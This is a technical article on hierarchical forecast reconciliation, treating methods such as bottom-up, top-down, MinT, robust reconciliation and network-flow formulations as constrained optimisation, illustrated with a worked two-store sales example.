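# Hierarchical forecast reconciliation as constrained optimisation: flow conservation, bounds and the choice of loss

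## Hierarchies, base forecasts and what it means to add up

Hierarchical forecast reconciliation adjusts a set of forecasts so that the forecasts for the parts sum to the forecast for the whole. The forecasts are of time series, which are quantities measured repeatedly, such as weekly sales or monthly visitor numbers. The series form a hierarchy when some of them are sums of others. For example, a country's electricity use is the sum of its regions' use, and a year's sales are the sum of twelve months' sales. Recorded data add up because the totals come from the parts, but forecasts usually don't, so a company's sales forecast for the whole business can differ from the sum of its forecasts for the stores. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) reviews applications in economics, energy, tourism, retail demand and demography.

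### Why there are several forecasts, and why they disagree

Different decisions need forecasts at different levels of detail. In retail, according to the textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies*, replenishing a store takes a forecast for one product in that store, replenishing the distribution centre takes a forecast for that product across all the stores it serves, and financial planners report revenue for whole divisions. In *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010) mention a maker of disposable tableware that wanted forecasts for all paper plates, each type of plate, and each type at each distribution outlet. The levels can also be periods of time. A store manager needs hourly forecasts for the deli counter, while the promotion planner looks at weekly totals.

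(Sometimes the same sales divide by product and also by region, with neither division nested in the other. The literature then speaks of grouped series. The definitions below carry over to them directly, as *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) notes.)

If the data add up and every forecast is the mean of the last twelve observations of its series, the forecasts also add up, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The same holds for any fixed weighted average of past values, provided the forecaster uses the same weights for every series. The forecasts can fail to add up when the forecaster picks and tunes a model for each series separately, which is normally sensible.

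*Forecasting hierarchies* has a simulated example with three products: sales of the first trend upwards, sales of the second are seasonal, and sales of the third fluctuate around a constant level. The trend and the seasonality are both weak in the total, and the automatic model selection chose simple exponential smoothing for it, which forecasts a flat line. A flat line cannot equal the sum of a rising forecast, a seasonal one and a constant one. Each model may suit its own series, but somebody still has to decide how much to order. In *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020) give the practical reason for wanting forecasts to agree, which is that different units of an organisation otherwise plan on different views of the future.

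### Two stores and a total

A company has two stores, A and B. Head office forecasts total sales of 100 units for next week. The stores' own forecasts are 70 and 50. Stacked with the total first, these numbers are the base forecast, the vector of original forecasts with one entry per series:

$$\hat y = (100,\ 70,\ 50).$$

The stores' forecasts sum to 120, which is 20 more than the total's.

There are two standard ways to write down the rule that this vector breaks. One builds all the series from the bottom-level ones, here the two stores. If $b = (b_A, b_B)$ holds the stores' sales, then all three series are

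$$y = Sb, \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first row of the summing matrix $S$ adds the stores to get the total, and the other two rows copy each store's sales unchanged. The alternative is to list the rules that $y$ must obey, one per row of a constraint matrix $C$:

$$Cy = 0, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Written out, this is $\text{total} - A - B = 0$. A vector is coherent if it satisfies every such constraint exactly. For the base forecast, $C\hat y = 100 - 70 - 50 = -20$. This entry is the discrepancy, and it is negative because the parts exceed the total. A reconciled forecast, written $\tilde y$, is a coherent vector that replaces $\hat y$.

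The two forms describe the same set of vectors, and the proof is short. Take $n_b$ bottom-level series and $n_a$ aggregates, and let $A$ be the matrix that computes the aggregates from the bottom level. Then $S$ is $A$ stacked on an identity matrix, and $C = [\,I \;\; -A\,]$. Any $y = Sb$ satisfies $Cy = Ab - Ab = 0$. Conversely, if $Cy = 0$, then the aggregates in $y$ equal $A$ times its bottom-level entries, so $y = Sb$ with those entries as $b$. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto work through a hierarchy with five bottom-level series and three aggregates, for which $S$ is $8 \times 5$ and the constraint matrix is $3 \times 8$. (Readers who consult their paper should know that its $C$ is the matrix here called $A$.)

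With $S$, the only unknowns are the bottom-level values, and any choice of them gives coherent forecasts. The form with $C$ keeps every series as a variable, which makes it easier to put a limit or penalty on an aggregate. It also suits systems with no obvious bottom level. For example, gross domestic product is both the sum of incomes and the sum of expenditures, so the detailed series on the two sides cannot all vary freely.

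It makes sense to require forecasts of expected values to be coherent, because expected values add. Other kinds of forecast need not add. For example, a 90% quantile forecast is a level that sales should stay below nine times out of ten. The 90% quantile for total sales is usually well below the sum of the stores' 90% quantiles, because a busy week in one store often coincides with a quiet week in another. *Forecasting hierarchies* gives quantile forecasts as the main case in which forcing forecasts to add up makes no sense. It also warns that forecasts chosen to minimise mean absolute percentage error are not additive.

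### Bottom-up and top-down

The oldest remedies for incoherence keep the forecasts at one level and derive the rest. Bottom-up forecasting keeps the stores' forecasts and replaces head office's forecast of 100 with their sum, which gives $(120, 70, 50)$.

Top-down forecasting keeps the total forecast of 100 and splits it between the stores. The shares can come from past sales. If each store has historically sold half, the result is $(100, 50, 50)$, whatever the stores' own forecasts are. The shares can also come from the stores' forecasts, which OTexts' *Single level approaches* recommends over historical shares because shares change over time. Store A then gets $70/120$ of the total and store B gets $50/120$, so the result is $(100, 58.3, 41.7)$. This method uses only the ratio of the stores' forecasts, so forecasts of 140 and 100 would give the same result.

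Hyndman and colleagues put such methods in one formula, $\tilde y = SP\hat y$, where the matrix $P$ turns the base forecast into bottom-level values and $S$ adds them up again. For the two stores,

$$P_{\text{bottom-up}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{top-down}} = \begin{bmatrix} p_A & 0 & 0 \\ p_B & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

with shares $p_A + p_B = 1$. A column of zeros in $P$ marks a forecast that the method throws away. Filling in those columns is the idea behind the later methods, and *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (2026) still frames reconciliation as the search for a good $P$.

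The information a method discards can affect its accuracy. In the three-product example, bottom-up forecasts captured the trend and the seasonality, and their mean absolute errors over the held-out year were 178, 65 and 122 for the products, against 203, 150 and 168 for top-down with historical shares. For the total, top-down was more accurate, with an error of 206 against 340 for bottom-up, because the forecast for the trending product was too high and raised the sum. This is one simulated data set, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how often each method is more accurate.

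A top-down forecast can be unbiased, meaning right on average, if the forecast of the total is unbiased and the fixed shares match the expected shares. Suppose expected sales are 70 and 50, the forecast of the total averages 120, and the shares are $7/12$ and $5/12$. The top-down forecasts then average 70 and 50. Hyndman and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that the top-down method can never give unbiased forecasts, even from unbiased base forecasts. OTexts repeats the claim for all top-down approaches. The algebra shows only that no fixed shares give unbiased forecasts for every possible pair of expected sales. That would require $SPS = S$, which bottom-up satisfies and top-down does not. In practice, expected shares drift and nobody knows them exactly, so the warning mostly holds.

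### Distance and convexity

Bottom-up and top-down are two of infinitely many ways to make $(100, 70, 50)$ coherent. Choosing the coherent forecast closest to the base forecast requires a measure of distance, and the usual measures come from norms.

A norm assigns a length to a vector. The length is zero only for the zero vector, multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by that number's absolute value, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. Three norms are common: the sum of the absolute entries, $\|d\|_1$; the square root of the sum of squares, $\|d\|_2$, which is ordinary distance; and the largest absolute entry, $\|d\|_\infty$. They give different results when applied to the adjustment $d = \tilde y - \hat y$ in the two-store example.

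| Method | Adjustment $d$ | $\lVert d\rVert_1$ | $\lVert d\rVert_2$ | $\lVert d\rVert_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | (20, 0, 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Top-down, forecast shares | (0, −11.7, −8.3) | 20 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

By total absolute change the two methods tie. By ordinary distance top-down stays closer to the base forecast.

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The coherent vectors form such a set. For example, the midpoint of $(120, 70, 50)$ and $(100, 58.3, 41.7)$ is $(110, 64.2, 45.8)$, which also adds up. The coherent vectors in this example form a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Whole numbers are the standard example of a set that is not convex, since the midpoint of 3 trucks and 4 trucks is 3.5, which is not a whole number.

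A function is convex if its value at any point on a segment is at most what linear interpolation between the endpoints would give. For example, the squared distance from the base forecast is 400 for the bottom-up answer and about 206 for the top-down one, an average of 303, but it is only about 151 at their midpoint. All norms are convex, by the triangle inequality. Over a convex set, every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse one. If the function is strictly convex (strictly below the interpolated value between any two distinct points), at most one point attains the minimum. Squared distance is strictly convex, but the sum of absolute changes is not.

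### The general problem

With these terms the whole task fits on one line:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ L(\tilde y, \hat y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\tilde y = 0, \quad \ell \le \tilde y \le u.$$

Sharma, Estella Aguerri and Guimarans (2025) state the problem in essentially this form in *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation on Networks*, with $\tilde y = S\tilde b$ in place of $C\tilde y = 0$. The problem consists of the aggregation constraints, the bounds and the adjustment loss.

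The constraints come from the structure of the data, so the forecaster does not choose them. Box bounds set a lower and an upper limit on each reconciled value, for example because sales cannot be negative or a store has limited stock. If store A can sell at most 60 units, the bottom-up answer $(120, 70, 50)$ violates this bound, while the top-down answer $(100, 58.3, 41.7)$ is still allowed. A series without a limit gets a bound of plus or minus infinity. The feasible set consists of the vectors that are coherent and within the bounds. It can be empty, for example, if two stores can sell at most 40 units each but the total must be 100.

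The adjustment loss $L$ measures how far the reconciled forecast has moved from the base forecast. It differs from forecast error, which is the gap between a forecast and what later happens. Sharma and colleagues set up the two as separate problems, one with the base forecast inside the loss and one with the future outcome. Only the loss with the base forecast can be computed on the day the forecast is due. Making that loss small does not guarantee a small forecast error, because the effect on error depends on the data and the loss.

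The feasible set is convex with or without bounds, as Sharma and colleagues point out. So if forecasts can be fractional, the loss determines how hard the problem is.

### From national accounts to networks

The problem is older than the forecasting literature on it. National accountants estimate a country's income, output and spending from separate, imperfect sources, and the raw figures do not satisfy the accounting identities that link them. Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, proposed adjusting the estimates by least squares, choosing the adjustments with the smallest weighted sum of squares so that less reliable figures move further. According to *Balancing the National Accounts* (2020), theirs was the first paper on the subject, and the least squares approach required more computing power than was available at the time. Byron (1978)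 made larger systems manageable with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in steps and avoids the computationally demanding closed-form calculation.

Meanwhile, forecasters mostly debated whether bottom-up or top-down forecasting was better. Grunfeld and Griliches (1960) favoured forecasting the aggregate because detailed data contain more errors, while Orcutt and others (1968) argued that aggregation destroys too much information. Hyndman and colleagues (2011) instead forecast every series and combined all the forecasts in a regression, an approach they acknowledged was similar to Stone's. To avoid estimating the covariances of thousands of forecast errors, they assumed that the errors approximately add up, in which case the best combination depends only on $S$. The assumption is strange because, if it held exactly, the base forecasts would already be coherent and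 would not need reconciling.

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, introduced MinT, which takes its weights from the covariance of the base forecast errors. MinT became the standard benchmark. It minimises a squared loss subject only to the adding-up constraints, so its reconciled forecasts can be negative, even for quantities like sales. Girolimetto (2025), in *Non-Negative Forecast Reconciliation*, compares ways to prevent this. In May 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Amazon recast the constraints as conservation of flow in a network and allowed box bounds and losses other than squared loss.

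## Squared error: the closest point and the role of weights

If the adjustment loss is a weighted sum of squares and there are no bounds, one formula solves the problem exactly. The loss is

$$L(\tilde y, \hat y) = \tfrac12\,(\tilde y - \hat y)'\,W\,(\tilde y - \hat y),$$

where the prime marks a transpose and the ½ only tidies the derivative. When the weight matrix $W$ is diagonal with entries $w_i$, this is half the sum of $w_i(\tilde y_i - \hat y_i)^2$, so a larger $w_i$ makes series $i$ more expensive to move. $W$ has to be symmetric and positive definite (every nonzero adjustment costs something), and no row of $C$ may be a combination of the other rows.

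### Deriving the formula

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives each constraint a multiplier, collected in a vector $\lambda$, and looks for a point where the derivative of $L + \lambda' C\tilde y$ is zero. Differentiating with respect to $\tilde y$ gives

$$W(\tilde y - \hat y) + C'\lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde y = \hat y - W^{-1}C'\lambda.$$

Now multiply by $C$. The left side vanishes because $\tilde y$ is coherent, which leaves $C\hat y = CW^{-1}C'\lambda$. Solving for $\lambda$ and substituting it back gives

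$$\tilde y = \hat y - W^{-1}C'\,(CW^{-1}C')^{-1}\,C\hat y.$$

The term $C\hat y$ on the right contains the discrepancies, and the matrices in front of it distribute them across the series. If the base forecast is already coherent, this term is zero and reconciliation leaves the forecast unchanged.

For the two stores with equal weights, $W$ is the identity matrix, $CC' = 3$ and $C\hat y = -20$. Then

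$$\tilde y = (100, 70, 50) + \tfrac{20}{3}(1, -1, -1) = (106.67,\ 63.33,\ 43.33).$$

The forecast for the total rises by a third of the gap, and each store's forecast falls by the same amount. The Euclidean distance from the base forecast is 11.5, compared with 14.3 for top-down and 20 for bottom-up.

Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, interpret the same result as an average. Store A has a direct forecast of 70 and an indirect forecast of 50, which is the total minus store B. With equal weights, the reconciled forecast is two thirds of the direct forecast plus one third of the indirect one, or 63.33. The reconciled total is likewise two thirds of its direct forecast, 100, plus one third of the sum of the store forecasts, 120.

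### Why it is a projection

The formula has the form $\tilde y = M\hat y$, with $M = I - W^{-1}C'(CW^{-1}C')^{-1}C$. The matrix $M$ maps every vector to a coherent one and leaves coherent vectors unchanged. It is therefore a projection, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

The shortest route from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle, and something similar holds here. The first-order condition says $W(\hat y - \tilde y) = C'\lambda$, so for any coherent vector $s$,

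$$s'W(\hat y - \tilde y) = (Cs)'\lambda = 0.$$

The line from the forecast to the closest point meets the plane at a right angle when the weights are equal. With other weights, it meets the plane at a slant on an ordinary plot and at a right angle only after rescaling the axes. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation* calls the two cases orthogonal and oblique.

The regression form comes from substituting $\tilde y = Sb$ and minimising over $b$ with no constraints. The derivative is zero when $S'W(Sb - \hat y) = 0$, so

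$$\tilde y = S\,(S'WS)^{-1}S'W\,\hat y.$$

This equals the earlier formula because both give the minimiser of the same strictly convex function over the coherent vectors. For the two stores, solving for $b$ gives $(190/3,\ 130/3)$, or about $(63.33,\ 43.33)$, as before.

The two forms require inverting matrices of different sizes. The matrix has one row per bottom-level series in the regression form and one row per constraint in the form with $C$. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) has 47,213 constraints on more than four billion forecasts, so only the form with $C$ is realistic there.

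### What the weights mean

With one constraint and a diagonal $W$, each series is adjusted by a share of the discrepancy proportional to $1/w_i$. Only relative weights matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. If head office's forecast of the total gets four times the weight of each store's forecast, the total is adjusted by a ninth of the discrepancy and the reconciled forecasts are $(102.22, 61.11, 41.11)$. As the weight on the total grows without limit, they approach $(100, 60, 40)$.

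A natural choice of $w_i$ is one over the variance of series $i$'s past forecast errors. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 50 for the total, 100 for store A and 50 for store B. Then store A's forecast moves by half the gap, and the reconciled forecasts are $(105, 60, 45)$.

MinT extends this to correlated errors. Let $e = y - \hat y$ be the base forecast error and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. MinT sets $W = \Sigma^{-1}$, which gives

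$$\tilde y = \hat y - \Sigma C'(C\Sigma C')^{-1}C\hat y.$$

(Most of the literature writes $W$ for the covariance itself, which is the inverse of the $W$ used here.)

If we keep the three variances but give head office's and store A's errors a covariance of 60 (a correlation of about 0.85), the reconciled forecasts become $(97.5, 60, 37.5)$. The total is now below both head office's forecast of 100 and the stores' combined 120. The gap suggests that store A's forecast was too high, and head office tends to err in the same direction as store A, so its forecast was probably too high as well. When $W$ is non-diagonal, we therefore cannot safely read a weight as the trust placed in one series.

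### The trace argument

Wickramasuriya and colleagues arrived at these weights by asking which linear reconciliation has the smallest total error variance. They considered maps $M = SP$ that satisfy $SPS = S$, or equivalently $PS = I$. Such a map leaves coherent vectors alone. The outcome $y$ is coherent, so $My = y$, and the reconciled error is

$$y - M\hat y = M(y - \hat y) = Me.$$

Its covariance matrix is $M\Sigma M'$. The diagonal entries are the error variances of the series, and their sum is the trace.

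Let $M^*$ be the MinT projection. Any other map in the class agrees with $M^*$ on coherent vectors, so the difference between them has the form $KC$ for some matrix $K$. The cross terms vanish, because $C\Sigma M^{*\prime} = C\Sigma - C\Sigma C'(C\Sigma C')^{-1}C\Sigma = 0$. What remains is

$$M\Sigma M' = M^*\Sigma M^{*\prime} + K\,(C\Sigma C')\,K'.$$

The last term has no negative entries on its diagonal, so departing from $M^*$ cannot lower any of the variances. MinT ("minimum trace") therefore minimises the error variance of every series, not just the sum of the variances, which is the trace. As long as $\Sigma$ is known, $M^*$ stays optimal even if the total matters more than the stores.

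*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* proves that every map with $PS = I$ amounts to averaging a direct forecast of each bottom-level series with indirect ones, using weights that sum to one. It also proves that MinT's weights are those given by Bates and Granger's 1969 formula for combining forecasts. The weights can be negative. In the correlated example, the reconciled total is a weighted average of the same kind, with a weight of 1.125 on head office's forecast and −0.125 on the sum of the stores' forecasts.

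### The unbiasedness condition

We usually require $SPS = S$ so that unbiased forecasts stay unbiased. If the base forecasts average to $S\beta$, where $\beta$ holds the expected bottom-level values, the reconciled ones average to $SPS\beta = S\beta$. For this to hold for every $\beta$, the map $SP$ must be a projection onto the coherent vectors. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) uses this result as its starting point for MinT.

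The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Wickramasuriya and colleagues state that it is both. Nguyen and colleagues, including Wickramasuriya, show that if the expected bottom-level values always lie in a smaller set, the condition only has to hold on that set. Their counterexample is a top-down forecast whose fixed shares match the expected ones, like the earlier forecast with shares of $7/12$ and $5/12$.

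They also argue that MinT relies on a very strong assumption, that the base forecasts are unbiased given the whole history of all the series. In practice each forecast usually comes from the history of its own series, so another series' past may well predict the forecast's error.

The trace argument doesn't need that assumption. Since $My = y$ holds exactly, the algebra also works for mean squared errors if $\Sigma$ is the average of $ee'$. Without the assumption, though, there is less reason to consider only maps with $PS = I$. All such maps have the form $\tilde y = \hat y + KC\hat y$, so they can correct the base forecasts using the disagreements among them, but not using their levels.

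How much this increases the error depends on what the forecasters know. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a total and two series in which the forecaster of one series knew next period's value of the common factor. The summed mean squared error was 7.776 for the base forecasts, 7.508 with equal weights and 4.343 with MinT. Regressing each series on all three base forecasts reduced it to 3.952, which matches the theoretical minimum of 4 up to simulation noise.

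In theory, dropping the condition can't increase the error, because it only adds candidates to the minimisation. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) proves the gain for every series when the relevant moments are known. In practice, the extra coefficients have to be estimated, which can increase the error. On 112 Australian tourism series, with ARIMA base forecasts (a standard family of single-series models), Nguyen and colleagues found that the unconstrained method without shrinkage raised average squared error by 341% over horizons of one to twelve months. Their best version with ridge shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, cut it by 9.9%.

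Proietti (2026), in *A note on forecast reconciliation*, derives the optimal reconciled predictor by a different route, using linear projection and a minimal set of assumptions about the reconciliation error. The basic idea of a linear projection is easy to see in the formula. Because $y$ is coherent, the discrepancy is $C\hat y = -Ce$, so its covariance with the error is $-\Sigma C'$ and its own variance is $C\Sigma C'$. The best linear prediction of the error from the discrepancy is then

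$$-\Sigma C'(C\Sigma C')^{-1}C\hat y,$$

which is exactly MinT's adjustment. So MinT can be read as predicting each forecast's error from how badly the forecasts disagree, and then correcting for it. Proietti's result also covers partial problems such as optimal linear disaggregation, where the total is given and only its parts need estimating. Setting the total's error variance to zero in the formula produces that case.

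### Estimating the covariance

Nobody knows $\Sigma$. Hyndman and colleagues' earlier regression needed the covariance of a different error, the gap between the base forecasts and their coherent expected values, and *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* recounts how Wickramasuriya and colleagues showed that the data cannot identify it. MinT's $\Sigma$ is at least estimable, because past forecasts and past outcomes reveal past errors. These are the usual estimates, with $\hat\Sigma$ for the sample covariance of one-step-ahead errors:

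| Name | Estimate of $\Sigma$ | What it assumes or does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (ordinary least squares) | $I$ | Equal variances, no correlation |
| Structural scaling | $\mathrm{diag}(S\mathbf 1)$ | Variance proportional to the number of bottom-level series in each sum |
| Variance scaling | $\mathrm{Diag}(\hat\Sigma)$ | Estimated variances, no correlation |
| Sample | $\hat\Sigma$ | Estimates every covariance |
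| Shrinkage | $\delta\,\mathrm{Diag}(\hat\Sigma) + (1-\delta)\hat\Sigma$ | Pulls covariances towards zero, with $0 \le \delta \le 1$ |

Forecasters usually reuse the one-step covariance estimate for later periods, assuming that the covariance only grows by a common factor as the horizon lengthens. This factor cancels in the formula.

As the number of series grows, the sample covariance matrix soon has too many entries to estimate reliably from the available data. For 112 series it has 6,328 distinct entries, and Nguyen and colleagues' first training window had 120 months. Shrinkage keeps the estimated variances and scales down the covariances, which are much noisier. According to *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), shrinkage estimates typically performed best in Wickramasuriya and colleagues' comparisons, and a form of shrinkage also performed best in later work on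 forecasts that must add up over time as well as across series.

Treating the estimated covariance as the true one also understates uncertainty. The covariance of the reconciled error is $\Sigma - \Sigma C'(C\Sigma C')^{-1}C\Sigma$, which doesn't contain $\hat y$, so the calculated uncertainty is the same whether the head office and store forecasts disagree by 2 units or by 200. *Modeling the uncertainty on the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) treats the covariance as unknown, and the resulting prediction intervals can be wider than those of the base forecasts when the disagreement is large.

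### Preparing for the worst covariance

Aikawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, keep to point forecasts and guard against a bad estimate by robust optimisation, which picks the decision with the best worst case. They put a lower and an upper limit on every entry of the inverse covariance, then choose $P$ to solve

$$\min_P\ \max_{Q}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - SP\hat y_t)'\,Q\,(y_t - SP\hat y_t),$$

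where $t$ runs over past periods and $Q$ ranges over the positive semidefinite matrices within the limits.

The limits come from a bootstrap, which resamples the past periods 5,000 times, computes a shrunk inverse covariance each time, and keeps the middle share $\alpha$ of the values for each entry. The method chooses $\alpha$ from six candidates between 0.5 and 1 using a held-out tenth of the past data. Replacing the inner maximisation with its dual minimisation turns the whole problem into a semidefinite programme (a convex problem in which some matrix must be positive semidefinite). Solving it took tens of seconds at these sizes, and Aikawa and colleagues say it would not be practical for very large hierarchies.

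They tested the method on four data sets, with base forecasts from Meta's Prophet library at its default settings. The table gives mean absolute error relative to the base forecasts, averaged over the series at each level, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Data | Series | Past periods | Top level: MinT | Top level: robust | Bottom level: MinT | Bottom level: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
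| Australian births | 10 | 516 months | 0.999 | 0.923 | 0.978 | 0.944 |
| Walmart sales | 14 | 261 weeks | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.868 | 0.741 |
| Swiss electricity | 31 | 353 days | 1.110 | 0.888 | 1.023 | 1.036 |
| Australian tourism | 35 | 68 quarters | 0.663 | 0.518 | 0.568 | 0.843 |

The robust method had lower error than MinT for the total in all four datasets. At the bottom level it was clearly worse than MinT on tourism and slightly worse on electricity. Aikawa and colleagues suggest that in those two cases the estimated covariance was already close to the true one, so guarding against errors in it only made the forecasts too cautious. This explanation is doubtful for tourism, which has about two past periods per series, by far the fewest of the four datasets.

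There is another possible explanation for the gains. The robust problem doesn't require $PS = I$, whereas MinT does, so the comparison changes two things at once. If the Prophet forecasts were biased, a free $P$ could correct the bias without any help from the worst-case part. A fairer test would give the same freedom to a method with a single fixed covariance. (The births data also need a second look. The list of nine "states and territories" includes AUS, so the national figure seems to count as one of its own parts.)

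### Weights for series of different sizes

Equal weights ignore the scale of each series. Suppose the total forecast is still 100, but the stores' forecasts are 117 and 3. The gap is again 20, and equal weights give $(106.67, 110.33, -3.67)$. The small store's forecast falls by 6.67, which is more than its original value, so it becomes negative.

Setting $w_i = 1/\hat y_i$ makes each series absorb the gap in proportion to its size. For the original two stores the shares are $100/220$, $70/220$ and $50/220$, so

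$$\tilde y = (109.09,\ 63.64,\ 45.45).$$

The forecast for the total rises by 9.09%, and each store's forecast falls by the same percentage. In the lopsided case, the reconciled forecasts are $(109.09, 106.36, 2.73)$. These weights would match the MinT weights if the errors were uncorrelated and had variances proportional to the forecasts. Counts of independent events roughly have such variances.

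These weights do not penalise squared percentage changes, which would require $w_i = 1/\hat y_i^2$. That choice gives $(111.49, 64.37, 47.13)$, and the percentage changes are unequal, at 11.5% for the total, 8.0% for store A and 5.7% for store B.

If the weights depend on the forecasts, $P$ changes with $\hat y$, and $PS = I$ no longer guarantees unbiasedness. With weights $1/\hat y_i$, the reconciled total is the harmonic mean of the two competing totals. Suppose expected sales are 120, the stores' forecasts always sum to 120, and head office forecasts 100 or 140 with equal probability. Both sources are unbiased, but the reconciled total is either $2 \times 100 \times 120/220 = 109.09$ or $2 \times 140 \times 120/260 = 129.23$, which averages 119.16. The bias is small here but grows with the disagreement between the two totals.

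### When the answer cannot be negative

Wang and colleagues prove that weights of $1/\hat y_i$ sometimes make a non-negativity bound unnecessary. Their theorem has these conditions:

- every base forecast is strictly positive;
- $W$ is diagonal with entries $1/\hat y_i$;
- the entries of $C$ are 0, 1 or −1, and no series appears in more than one constraint.

Then the closed-form solution has no negative entries. For a constraint whose two sides have base forecasts summing to $p$ and $q$, the formula multiplies every forecast on the first side by $2q/(p+q)$ and every forecast on the second by $2p/(p+q)$. Neither factor can be negative. The theorem's stronger conclusion, that the solution is positive, also requires at least one series on each side, since a constraint such as $y_1 + y_2 = 0$ forces both to zero. The constraints only need to be non-overlapping after being rewritten in an equivalent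 form, because the rewriting doesn't change the solution.

Any hierarchy with three levels breaks the last condition, because a series in the middle is a part in one constraint and a total in another. For example, if a total is forecast at 1, its two children at 10 and 1, and the first child's own two children at 5 each, then with weights $1/\hat y_i$ the second child's reconciled value is −0.43. Wang and colleagues give a different counterexample, in which two totals share an item and that item's reconciled value is −0.25.

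The exact form of the weights matters too. The theorem doesn't cover the weights Wang and colleagues use in their experiments, which are $1/\hat y_i^2$ multiplied by an importance factor that runs from 1 for weekly forecasts of single items to 50,000 for monthly forecasts of broad categories. With weights $1/\hat y_i^2$ alone, if the forecasts are 2 for the total and 10, 5 and 5 for its children, the first child's reconciled forecast is −1.69.

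### Top-down and bottom-up as limits

In a second theorem, Wang and colleagues show that extreme weights reproduce the two oldest methods. The theorem applies to trees, where each series has at most one parent, and again assumes strictly positive base forecasts. Let the depth $D$ of a series be 0 at the top and increase by 1 with each step down, and let its height $H$ be the maximum depth minus $D$.

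The top-down limit comes from setting $w_i = M^{H(i)}/\hat y_i$, where $M$ is now a number, and letting $M$ grow without limit. The top-level forecasts then stay fixed, and each parent's value is divided among its children in proportion to their base forecasts. This is top-down forecasting with forecast shares, applied level by level. A parent may have several breakdowns, for example by region and by product, because each can be scaled to sum to the parent's value.

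The weights $w_i = M^{D(i)}/\hat y_i$ give the bottom-up limit, in which the bottom-level forecasts stay fixed and every forecast above them becomes their sum. This requires a strict tree, in which each parent has exactly one set of children. If a total is split both by region and by product, and the regions sum to 120 but the products to 110, no value of the total can preserve both sets of forecasts.

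The two stores show how the weights move the answer between the limits:

| Weights | Total | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down limit | 100 | 58.33 | 41.67 |
| Top-heavy, $M = 10$ | 101.54 | 59.23 | 42.31 |
| $1/\hat y_i$ (either scheme with $M = 1$) | 109.09 | 63.64 | 45.45 |
| Bottom-heavy, $M = 10$ | 117.86 | 68.75 | 49.11 |
| Bottom-up limit | 120 | 70 | 50 |

The division by $\hat y_i$ is necessary for the top-down limit. If the total is fixed and the stores have equal weights, each store loses 10 units and the answer is $(100, 60, 40)$, which doesn't preserve the stores' ratio.

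In this setting, the unconstrained solution is non-negative in the limit as $M$ grows but can be negative for finite $M$, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that it is always non-negative. In the three-level example above, top-heavy weights with $M = 2$ give the smaller child −0.22, although its limit is $1/11$. With $M = 10$ it is just above zero. Wang and colleagues had to impose non-negativity as a bound in their largest run, which used the $1/\hat y_i^2$ weights, because the negative entries of the unconstrained solution had a Euclidean norm of about 5.4 million units.

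## When adding up is a network flow

A network consists of nodes joined by one-way connections called arcs, and each arc carries an amount called its flow. Flow conservation is the rule that what enters a node equals what leaves it, apart from any stated supply or demand there. If $x_a$ is the flow on arc $a$ and $g_v$ is the supply at node $v$ (negative for a demand), the rule is

$$\sum_{a \text{ out of } v} x_a \;-\; \sum_{a \text{ into } v} x_a \;=\; g_v .$$

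In the minimum-cost flow problem, each arc has a capacity and a cost, and the goal is to find the lowest-cost flow that satisfies conservation at every node. Fast special-purpose algorithms can solve it, and for some costs it has whole-number solutions. Both properties are useful for forecasts, so it helps to know which reconciliation problems have this form.

### From a tree to a network

An aggregation constraint has the same form as flow conservation at a node with no supply, where the total flows in and the parts flow out. Building the network for a tree takes four steps.

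1. Draw one node for each aggregate, plus one node for the outside world.
2. Draw one arc for each series, from the node of the series' parent to the series' own node. The top series has no parent, so its arc starts at the outside node. A bottom-level series has no node of its own, so its arc ends at the outside node.
3. Use the box bounds of the series as the minimum and maximum flow on its arc.
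4. Use the series' term in the adjustment loss as the cost of the arc.

The two-store example, with store A limited to 60 units, has one aggregate and therefore two nodes.

| Arc | From | To | Base forecast | Bounds | Cost under squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Outside | Company | 100 | 0 to ∞ | $\tfrac12 w_1(x-100)^2$ |
| Store A | Company | Outside | 70 | 0 to 60 | $\tfrac12 w_2(x-70)^2$ |
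| Store B | Company | Outside | 50 | 0 to ∞ | $\tfrac12 w_3(x-50)^2$ |

Conservation at the company node requires total − A − B = 0, which gives the only row of $C$. Conservation at the outside node is the same equation with the signs reversed, so it adds no new constraint.

In a deeper tree, a series in the middle flows from its parent's node into its own. Every series therefore appears in exactly two conservation equations, with opposite signs. The coefficients of these equations form the node-arc incidence matrix, which has a row for each node and a column for each arc. Each column has one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere.

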